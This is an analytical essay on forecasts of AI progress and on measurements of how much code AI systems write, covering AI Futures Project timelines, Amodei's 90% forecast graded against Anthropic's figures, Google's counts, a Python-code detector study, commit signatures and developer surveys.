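They have also changed the milestone to an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers to do so. This is a lower bar than full automation of programming, since a company could choose the AI even if its engineers were still very useful. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The group had shortened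 its doubling time for AI time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and the required horizon from three years of work to one. In a simple extrapolation from a 16-hour horizon in May 2026, those two changes alone would move the date from spring 2030 to September 2028.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were less happy with the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they conceded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. Doubling the gain makes them twice as fast, and doubling it again makes them three times as fast.

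In November the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. METR had investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, a speedup reached five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%.

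All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would rather rely on such AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone is harder than automated coding because research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running. Their simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

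The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them extrapolate from about a year of data from Anthropic. The forecasters published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors and haven't determined why their earlier model was wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thought the revision went in the right direction but too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

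### A panel that expects 2050

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when they expect AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

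Much of the difference from the AI Futures dates comes from the use of a different milestone. A machine could run an AI company's research and still be worse than a good lawyer at calming a client. The panel's condition also requires a commercial product that a majority of panelists would call artificial general intelligence (AGI), and meeting that requirement could take years longer than building the system.

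The 2050 date also assumes that the milestone is reached this century, leaving out the 20% chance that it isn't. For the overall chance to be 50%, the conditional chance must reach 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). Experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which suggests an overall median in the late 2050s. The panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, and some members would presumably give earlier dates now.

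But the panel also expected slower progress on METR's own benchmark. The best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. Reaching 8 hours takes about 2.4 doublings, which would happen in early 2027 if the horizon doubled every four months and in September 2027 if it doubled every seven. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. These dates are later than even the slower trend implies, so the panelists must have expected the trend to slow or given it little weight.

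So far that caution looks excessive. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

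## Dario Amodei's forecast of 90% machine-written code, and Anthropic's own figures

On 10 March 2025, a month before *AI 2027* came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Anthropic's own merged code probably took 8 to 12 months longer than that to reach 90%, and the software industry as a whole still doesn't seem to have done so.

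### The forecast and its grounds

In the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei describes a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and predicts that "we'll be there in three to six months". He adds that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". The 90% was therefore due between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and "essentially all" by 10 March 2026. Amodei gave no probability for either, and because he said only that the second "may" happen, no outcome could prove him wrong about it.

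Amodei attached a condition that many people left out when they repeated the forecast. Programmers would still have to specify what app they wanted, make the overall design decisions, fit the new code to other people's code, and judge whether a design was secure. At the shoe shop, the programmer would still decide whether customers can combine two discount codes, and the model would write the code that enforces her decision. Amodei expected people to become more productive as long as they kept these parts of the job, but he thought AI would eventually take over these parts too.

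Amodei based his forecast mainly on scaling, the trend in which models get better at all kinds of mental work when developers train them with more computation and data. He said that in 2019, when models could barely write a coherent paragraph, he and his colleagues predicted that within five years models would help people code and would know as much as people do. He was 70 or 80% confident that the same trend would produce models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in another two to four years. Like Kurzweil's price curve, the trend is a reason to expect progress, but it doesn't show when models will write a given share of code.

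Amodei's other ground for the forecast was "what we are finding", presumably at Anthropic. But the company later reported that Claude had written only a low single-digit percentage of its merged code before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview. So Amodei was predicting a rise from a few per cent to 90% within about half a year. A share of 3% that doubled every month would pass 90% in five months, so the forecast may have looked reasonable to somebody used to exponential growth. But a share can't keep doubling as it nears 100%, and the last teams to change their habits are likely to take the longest.

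Amodei also didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took the forecast to cover "all the code produced", a natural reading because he was answering a question about jobs across the economy. He later defended it as a claim about Anthropic and some of its customers. The original forecast would have failed Tetlock's clairvoyance test, because someone who could see all the code written in 2025 would still have had to ask which code to count.

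### The claim of success in autumn 2025

In September 2025, as the six months ran out, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He complained that people thought the forecast had failed because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. His complaint is fair, but 70% would still have fallen short of the 90% he forecast.

In October, at a conference run by the software company Salesforce, he went further and told its chief executive, Marc Benioff, that the forecast was now "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Mint's headline, *90% of code at Anthropic now written by AI*, left out that qualification.

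Amodei told Benioff that a company in this position needs just as many engineers, or more. They would edit Claude's code, write the hardest 10% and supervise groups of models, becoming "10 times more productive". By Brooks's cap, they would reach that figure only if writing code were their whole job and the model's share of it took no human time. The shoe-shop programmer, who spends 16 of her 40 hours writing code, would be only about 1.6 times as fast.

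Redwood Research published *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, a little over seven months after the forecast. Greenblatt gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt by judging him on Anthropic alone. He counted the kind of code that employees write or might have written, probably measured by what they commit to the company's codebases. He included code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, but left out code that models produce during their training and probably also scripts that people run once and throw away.

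On that basis he put the AI-written share of merged code at "more like 50%", with a minority of teams at around 90%. If every useful line counted, including one-off scripts, he thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. He based these estimates on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff, not on a count of lines, so the 50% could be some way off, but it would have to be very far off for the forecast to have been right.

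Greenblatt mainly criticized Amodei's claim of success. He thought Amodei had called a false statement "absolutely true", partly taken it back a moment later and then let the press repeat the first version. Amodei had an incentive to do so, because the claim made both his forecasts and Anthropic's progress look better. Greenblatt worried about what this meant for Anthropic's more important forecasts, such as powerful AI by early 2027. He also defended Amodei against people who had dropped the "may" from the twelve-month forecast, and praised him for making short-term predictions at all.

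Greenblatt interpreted "three to six months" as a median of about 4.5 months and a 65% chance of success within six. The forecast failed, so its Brier score is 0.65² ≈ 0.42, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50%. Greenblatt preferred to score in bits, where a forecaster gains one bit over a rival by giving twice the probability to the actual outcome. Amodei's implied chance of failure was 35%, so someone who had said 80% would gain log₂(0.8/0.35) ≈ 1.2 bits, and someone certain of failure would gain 1.5. Greenblatt guessed that he would have won a little over one bit. That is a modest penalty for one forecast, though it would add up if Amodei kept making the same mistake.

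He wanted Anthropic to publish the share in an official document and state exactly what it counted. The company did so eight months later.

### How Anthropic counts its 80%

Anthropic's first attempt, which was less exact, came in January 2026, when *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* put the share of code written "with Claude Code assistance" at 70–90% across the company's teams. The tool behind the figure matches records of Claude Code sessions with the changes programmers later submit, and counts a line only when there is strong evidence that the agent was involved. But assistance is a looser standard than authorship, since a programmer who rewrites half of the agent's code has still had its assistance.

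Shortly afterwards Amodei told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, though this time he called it "a very weak criterion". He listed progressively harder ones: models writing all the lines, models doing 90% and then 100% of a software engineer's current tasks, and finally a 90% fall in demand for engineers. Patel pointed out that compilers already write all the lines in some sense, and Amodei agreed that the share of lines was very different from the gain in productivity.

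Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and finally defined how such a figure was measured. It is the share of lines merged to production, the code the company runs, that company records can trace to Claude. According to a footnote, this may understate Claude's share because gaps in the tracing credit some of its lines to others, and because the remaining lines include code generated automatically by other programs rather than typed by people.

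Suppose Anthropic merges 100 lines and traces 82 of them to Claude. Of the other 18, Claude wrote 4 that weren't traced to it, a conventional program generated 6, and people typed 8. The official share is 82%, but Claude wrote 86 of the 94 lines that came from either Claude or a person, or 91%. Anthropic hasn't published how much of its code is untraced Claude output or conventionally generated, so outsiders can't calculate the real figure on this second basis.

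Anthropic's leaders continued to put the share at 90% or more. In May, the same month as the 80% measurement, the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said it was "90%-plus", according to Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*. According to the footnote, the leaders' estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Researchers write a lot of code that never reaches production, such as a script that draws one graph or tests an idea that fails. Including this code is reasonable if the question is who does the typing, and people are probably more willing to let a model write it because a mistake in it does less damage. For example, if Claude wrote 820 of 1,000 merged lines and 980 of 1,000 lines of scripts and experiments, its overall share would be 90%.

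Anthropic next gave a higher but less clear figure in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October 2026. The prospectus put Claude's share of contributions to the company's codebase in September at more than 90%. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also doesn't make clear how much of Claude's code reaches production without people editing it.

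Anthropic benefits from a high figure because it sells Claude Code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that the June report came out about a week after the company confidentially filed to go public. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that several of its operating figures come from internal systems that no outside party has verified. The prospectus is still more credible than a remark on stage, because investors can sue over false statements in it, but it lacks the precise definition that Greenblatt asked for.

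### Grading the forecast for Anthropic and for the industry

The table shows the share of code attributed to Claude, or to AI generally, at Anthropic.

| Date | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code |
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | Amodei's estimate, no definition |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged code, Greenblatt's estimate |
| October 2025 | Closer to 90% than 50% | All useful code, Greenblatt's estimate |
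| January 2026 | 70–90% | Code written with Claude Code's assistance |
| May 2026 | More than 80% | Merged lines traced to Claude |
| May 2026 | 90% or more | Leaders' estimate, with scripts and experiments |
| September 2026 | More than 90% | "Contributions" to the codebase |

Amodei's forecast was wrong about the date for merged code at Anthropic, but right that the change would be very large. A month after the deadline, the share was around half. If the May and September 2026 figures are comparable, it probably passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei spoke. Greenblatt had expected 9 to 15 months, so he may also have been slightly optimistic, unless the share passed 90% earlier and gaps in Anthropic's tracing hid it. If one-off scripts count, the forecast may have come true on time or only a little late, but nobody measured that share at the time.

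Amodei's forecast that AI would write "essentially all" code by March 2026 didn't come true for merged code at Anthropic. In May 2026, the company could trace only a little more than 80% of it to Claude. His condition about programmers has held up better, since engineers at Anthropic still direct and review the work. The company's staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026.

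The forecast was wrong for the industry as a whole. Thubron collected companies' own figures in May 2026, eight months after the deadline, and none except Anthropic had reached 90%. Microsoft reported 20–30%, Airbnb 60%, Google 75% and the financial company Chime 84%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some describe new code, some shipped code and some AI-assisted work. They also come from technology companies that were keen to publicise them, so the share at an ordinary insurer or hospital was probably lower. Even in late November 2026, only 17.5% of new public proposals to change code on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, carried Claude Code's marker, according to Amplifying (2026). Other agents and unmarked code would add to that share.

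BT predicted that machines would write "most" software, a lower threshold than Amodei's 90%. Greenblatt estimates that machines began writing most of Anthropic's merged code in about October 2025, nearly eight years after the end of BT's forecast range.

### How the share can rise without replacing any human code

The machine-written share of code can rise because a model writes lines that programmers would otherwise have typed, or because it adds lines that nobody would otherwise have written. Anthropic's figures are consistent with a lot of added code.

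In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer could therefore be typing more code than before Claude Code existed, even though Claude's share has gone from a few per cent to 80%. Suppose she merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all typed by hand, and now merges 800. If Claude wrote at least 80% of those, at most 160 came from elsewhere, which is still 1.6 times her entire output in 2024.

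If total output is m times its old level and the lines Claude didn't write are r times the old total, Claude's share is 1 − r/m. If the engineer types as much as she did in 2024, r is 1 and Claude's share of her eightfold output is 87.5%. To reach 90%, she would need to merge ten times as much code as before if she typed no less, or type 90% less if her total stayed the same.

These are upper limits, and people probably type much less. Some of the 160 lines come from other programs or from Claude itself, and one employee told colleagues that it had been about five months since they last wrote any code. January's figures also suggest that Claude was replacing a good deal of human work. Engineers were then merging 67% more proposed changes a day than before. If lines of code had grown at the same rate, and 10–30% of them involved no help from Claude Code, the unassisted lines would have been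 only 17–50% of the old total. But the share alone doesn't show how much of Claude's code replaced human work and how much added to it.

The calculation also combines the 80%, which covers all the code the company merged, with the eightfold rise, which describes a typical engineer. Suppose nine engineers each merge 800 lines a day, up from 100 in 2024, and Claude writes 70% of them. A tenth engineer runs a team of agents and merges 8,000 lines a day, 95% of them written by Claude. Claude's share across the group is 83%, but each of the nine still merges 240 lines a day that Claude didn't write, which is 2.4 times their 2024 total rather than the 1.6 times the calculation gives.

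Rai writes in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If it was exactly 45 times, and Claude wrote at least 90% of it, the rest could be up to 4.5 times an engineer's 2024 output. Hiring would raise the company's total further. If the number of engineers grew in line with total staff, about 5.6-fold since the end of 2024, the company would produce about 250 times as much code as in 2024, and the code Claude didn't write could be up to 25 times the 2024 total. People at Anthropic could therefore be writing far more code than in 2024, even if they write less than a tenth of the company's total.

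The jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter is odd. Engineers may have started merging more than five times as much code as they did in spring. But a few people merging enormous amounts can raise the average a lot without changing the figure for a typical engineer, and the prospectus may count contributions differently from the June report.

Neither multiple is a reliable measure of the gain in productivity. Anthropic called its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In March 2026 the company polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, since people can overestimate how much AI helps them. Amodei had told Patel a few weeks earlier that coding models gave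 a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic still didn't believe its AI research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

These estimates can all be roughly right because they measure different things. If half of the research process becomes four times as fast, and the other half, such as waiting for chips to finish an experiment, takes as long as before, the whole process is only 1.6 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.125)). Some of the extra code also does work that would never have justified an engineer's time. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic wouldn't have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the fixes, though useful, didn't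 save the company four years of work.

### Code quality, review and the choice of goals

A high share of code written by Claude would be harmful if the code were bad. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic judged the code by whether it works and whether another engineer can understand and extend it. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and a person would normally have needed two or three days.

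The success rates come from another copy of Claude, which read each session and judged whether the agent had clearly succeeded without needing correction. A session can therefore look successful because the engineer skimmed the result and missed a bug. Anthropic acknowledged that the mix of tasks also changes over time, so some of the rise may come from changes in what people chose to hand over, but a gain of 50 percentage points would be hard to explain that way alone.

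The evidence on whether people can understand and extend the code is weaker because it consists of staff opinion. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, but they didn't all agree. Naur would have asked whether anyone still held the theory of the program. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

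Somebody also has to check all this code. If the shoe-shop programmer used to spend 4 hours a week reading changes and the number of lines rises eightfold, she needs 32 hours at the same reading speed. This is why human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company describes it with Amdahl's law, which applies the arithmetic of Brooks's cap to computing.

To address this, Anthropic has Claude read every proposed change before it merges. The company reviewed past failures of its claude.ai website and found that this automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. That is a useful addition because engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms it would have raised. A reviewer with the same training as the code's author may also have some of the same blind spots,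 which matters more as people read less of the code themselves.

Claude is strongest when somebody else has set the goal. In one regular test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

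In another experiment, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On the scoring scale, 0% was the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% was that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

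To test judgment more directly, Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended compared their suggestions with what the researcher had done. It judged the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. This was an easy standard because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when people chose badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

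Anthropic concluded that large gaps remained in how well Claude chooses goals, in both engineering and research. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That is far below the share of code that Claude writes. According to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said in its amended prospectus that it doesn't expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive generations of leading models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible.

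## How much of the world's new code machines write

Anthropic sells a coding agent and its employees are unusually keen to use it, so its share of 80–90% is a poor guide to code elsewhere. Most of the world's code sits on private company servers, where outsiders can't count it. Estimates therefore come from companies' reports about themselves, a detector for machine-written code in public projects, the marks coding agents leave on their work, and surveys of programmers. Each method counts something different, and the results for 2026 range from 4% to more than 90%.

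### Google's figures and how Google counts

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (McKenna, 2024). *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives around 30% for 2025. Pichai later put the share at 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026 (*Cloud Next '26*, 2026). He described the 75% as AI-generated code that engineers had approved, but he didn't explain how Google measured it.

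Google had published an exact definition for an earlier measure. In 2024 its engineers used AI mainly for code completion, in which a model suggests the next few words or lines and the engineer presses a key to accept them. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, divided the number of accepted characters by the total number accepted or typed. In June 2024 the result was 50%, about twice the share that Pichai reported four months later.

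Engineers are unlikely to have halved their use of AI over one summer, so the two figures were probably measured differently. Pasted text may explain part of the gap, because it was excluded in June. If the shoe-shop programmer types 300 characters, accepts 300 from the model and pastes 600 from another file, the model's share is 50% without the pasted text and 25% with it.

The share would be much higher if it included everything the model drafted. Google's engineers accepted 37% of the suggestions they saw. At that rate, and with suggestions of equal length, the model would have to draft about 810 characters for a programmer to accept 300. If she typed another 300 herself, the model would have drafted 73% of everything the two wrote.

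*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google engineers, restates Pichai's figure more loosely, as over 75% of code "written or drafted by AI". That wording counts a function even if an engineer later rewrites it. It also omits the word "new", so the figure could be read as covering Google's whole codebase of billions of lines. Some of the code that models write at Google is also later removed or replaced. In a trial with 29,000 developers, a version of Google's Gemini model trained on the company's own code raised the survival rate of AI-written code by about 17%, which would have been impossible if nearly all of it already survived.

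Changes in counting may therefore explain part of the rise from 25% to 75%. Most of it is probably real, since Google moved from code completion towards agents during those 18 months and other companies report similar shares. Snap, which makes Snapchat, reached 65% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026), and Meta was aiming for about Google's level by mid-year.

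In an October 2026 interview covered in Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, Pichai called the number "meaningless" because AI now deeply influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that Google instead tracks how many changes engineers submit and how many they have to reverse. Those are better measures of whether AI helps, but BT's forecast was about who writes the code, and "influenced" is too loose a standard for that. A function that an engineer typed by hand would count as influenced if she had first asked a model how the old version worked.

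### Kevin Scott's forecast of 95% by 2030

In spring 2025 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, forecast that AI would write 95% of code by 2030. Google could reach that share well before then if its figures are roughly right.

The ratio of machine-written to human-written code is easier to extrapolate than the machine-written share of the total. At Google the ratio was about 1 to 3 in October 2024, 1 to 1 a year later and 3 to 1 in April 2026, so it tripled in about 12 months and then again in about 6. Reaching a 95% share, or 19 to 1, would take about 1.7 more triplings. Google would do that by February 2027 at the faster rate and by December 2027 at the slower one.

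This extrapolation uses three rounded figures that Google may not have counted in the same way. The last few per cent may also take longer, because they are likely to include code for unusual hardware and for systems where a mistake would be very expensive. If Scott meant all code everywhere, Google's share is only weak evidence, because a bank that keeps agents away from its payment system would count against the forecast even if Google reached 99%.

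### A detector for machine-written Python

Researchers can use public code to measure the share without relying on companies' claims. GitHub stores each public project's history as a series of commits, which are saved sets of changes with an author and a date. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise machine-written code and ran it on commits from 2019 to 2024. They looked only at functions in the programming language Python. A function is a block of code that does one job, such as calculating sales tax.

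The method works like this:

1. The team collected about 4,000 functions that people had written, many of them from 2018, before capable models existed.
2. A language model described each function in English.
3. A second model wrote a new function from the description alone, so the team had a human-written and a machine-written version of the same job.
4. The team trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart, using each function's words, its comments and the way data moves between its variables.
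5. They ran the classifier on 5 million functions and corrected the result for the classifier's mistakes.

They used a separate model for the third step because one that had seen the original function might have reproduced some of its quirks. According to the first version of the study (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), a function counted only if a commit changed more than 80% of its lines. The sample covered 100,097 developers in the United States and a total of 60,000 from China, France, Germany, India and Russia, with 2,000 from each country per year.

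The classifier had an AUC of 0.96, which means that, given a random human-written function and a random machine-written one, it rates the machine-written one as more likely to be machine-written 96% of the time. The team also reported an average true-positive rate of 0.95. The correction matters even with these good scores, because a small error rate can distort the estimate when most of the functions are human-written.

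Let d be the share of functions that the classifier flags, t the share of machine-written functions it catches, and f the share of human-written functions it flags by mistake. The estimated true share is

y = (d − f)/(t − f)

Suppose the classifier catches 95% of machine-written functions, wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones, and flags 35% of a batch. The estimated machine-written share is then (0.35 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10), or about 29%. If the false-positive rate is actually 15%, the true share is 25%, and if it is 5%, the true share is 33%. An error of five percentage points in the false-positive rate therefore changes the estimate by about four points.

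Both error rates could have drifted after 2018. Programmers who read a lot of model-written code may start to write like a model, which would make the estimate too high. Newer models may write less like the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models whose code was used to train the classifier, which would make the estimate too low. The team tested the classifier on code from newer models and from real conversations with chatbots, and it still worked, though somewhat less accurately.

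By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 23–24% in Germany and France, and 20% in India. The first version of the study put Russia at 15% and China at 12%. China's figure is less certain because many programmers there use Gitee, a rival to GitHub. The American share had been about zero in 2020, three years after BT's forecast range ended.

Developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced, but the experienced developers seem to have gained more. Daniotti and colleagues compared each developer's output at different levels of AI use and found that going from none to 29% was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits per quarter. The rise was 6.2% among senior developers, and there was no significant effect among beginners. They estimated that the United States spends $637 billion to $1,063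 billion a year on coding labour, so a 3.6% gain would be worth $23 billion to $38 billion. However, the study didn't measure the quality of the code.

These results suggest that in 2024 AI mostly wrote code that people would otherwise have typed themselves. If commits are a fair measure of the amount of code, total output rose by 3.6% and people wrote 71% of it, so they wrote about 74% as much code as before (0.71 × 1.036). At Anthropic two years later, output had grown so much that engineers could have written more code than before even as Claude's share passed 80%.

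Python makes up only about 17% of the code on GitHub, and programmers may use AI more or less in other languages. Daniotti and colleagues were somewhat reassured that their US figure was close to the shares that Microsoft and Amazon had claimed. Google's figure for October 2024 was also similar. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but it may be partly luck, because the figures depend heavily on the unit used. Google's were 25% and 50% in the same year.

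The study's abstract, published in January 2026, also describes the 29% with the word "currently", but the data end in December 2024, two months before Anthropic released Claude Code. The Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute that led the research, broadened the claim when it announced that developers were creating around a third of all new software functions in the United States "with the support of AI systems". That wording omits the study's restriction to Python code in public projects, and it describes code that AI wrote as code that AI helped with.

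### Counting the marks that agents leave

Some agents label their own work. By default, Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as a co-author to the description of each commit, so anyone can search public GitHub for that line. Amplifying's *Claude Code* estimates that 2.5 million commits made in the week ending 23 August 2026 had this line. By Amplifying's count, Claude Code's users opened about 4.4 million pull requests (proposals to merge commits into a project) in the eight weeks to 16 August, and projects merged 92% of them.

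The weekly figure is rough. It was 48% lower than the week before, and Amplifying warns that its estimates can swing by 30 to 40% from one measurement to the next. A fall of that size in August was probably caused more by GitHub's search results than by a change in what programmers were doing.

Several things make any count of signatures too low as a measure of machine-written code:

- Private projects don't appear in it at all, and most companies keep their code private.
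- Many projects combine all the commits in a pull request into one before merging it, and the signature can get lost.
- Users can turn the signature off.
- Code completion leaves no mark, and neither does code that a programmer copies from a chatbot.
- Each agent signs differently, so a count for Claude Code misses its rivals.

Signatures can also exaggerate the machine's part, since a signed commit may include lines the programmer typed. Nor do they measure the code's importance. If the café owner's agent builds three booking pages and he abandons two, each counts as much as a change to software that banks use. In a sample of 120 pull requests, the median time from opening to merging was 20 minutes, which suggests that many users were simply accepting an agent's work into their own projects.

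Shares are more useful than totals here, but only two are available. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2026 that Claude Code wrote 4% of all public commits, twice its share a month earlier. In June, 18% of a sample of 600 public pull requests carried Claude Code's mark, give or take about three percentage points. These figures can't be joined into one trend because the first is a share of commits and the second is a share of pull requests. A pull request may contain one commit or many, and people who work alone often commit changes without opening a pull request.

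GitHub counted nearly a billion commits in 2025, about 25% more than in 2024. If people had made as many commits as the year before and agents had made all the additional ones, agents would have made 20% of the 2025 total (0.25/1.25). Their share could be higher only if they also replaced commits that people used to make. The growth also makes signature counts harder to interpret, because 2.5 million commits is a smaller share of a larger total.

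### What programmers report

Surveys can reach programmers whose code is private. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found in its 2026 survey that 90% of developers use coding agents every week and that AI generates 47% of new code (Cross, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, 2026). Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers. The respondents estimated that AI "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025 (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026).

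Including "assisted" code can change the answer a lot. Suppose the shoe-shop programmer merges 100 lines. The model wrote 30 that she kept unchanged and another 20 that she rewrote heavily, and she typed the other 50 after the model had explained the old code to her. AI generated 30% of her lines, generated or significantly assisted 50%, and influenced all of them. Judging by the wording alone, Sonar's figure should be higher than JetBrains's, but it is lower. JetBrains ran its survey later, which may explain this, since agents improved a lot between 2025 and 2026. The two companies also surveyed different people.

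Both numbers depend on people's impressions. Few programmers track which of their lines came from a model, and someone who spends an hour correcting 20 lines may remember them as her own work. People who answer a tool-maker's survey may also be more interested in new tools than the average programmer.

A survey that averages programmers' answers can understate the machine-written share of code, even when everyone answers accurately, because it counts each person equally regardless of how much code they produce. Suppose a programmer at an insurer writes 100 lines a week, 20% of them with a model, while another at a start-up directs several agents and merges 900 lines, 90% of them machine-written. Their average share is 55%, but machines wrote 830 of their 1,000 lines, or 83%. The same gap appears in a survey if heavy users of agents produce much more code than other people, as they do at Anthropic.

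Surveys of developers also leave out people like the café owner, who has never thought of himself as a developer. Machines write nearly all the code in projects like his.

### Where "most new code" is true

The table lists these measurements with Anthropic's own. The last column shows whether each figure is likely to overstate or understate the machine-written share of new code, either at the company concerned or in the wider group.

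| Source | What it counts | Date | Figure | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and Tabachnyk | Accepted characters, out of accepted plus typed, at Google | June 2024 | 50% | Too high, because it omits pasted text |
| McKenna | New code at Google | October 2024 | Over 25% | Unclear, no published method |
| Pichai | New code at Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | Unclear, no published method |
| Pichai | New code at Google that engineers approved | April 2026 | 75% | Probably too high if it includes rewritten drafts |
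| Anthropic | Merged lines traced to Claude | May 2026 | Over 80% | Too low, because some lines go untraced |
| Daniotti and colleagues | New Python functions by US developers in public projects | End of 2024 | 29% | Too low for 2026, either way for 2024 |
| SemiAnalysis | Public commits by Claude Code | Early 2026 | 4% | Much too low, because it covers one agent |
| Amplifying | Public pull requests with Claude Code's mark | June 2026 | 18% | Too low, for the same reason |
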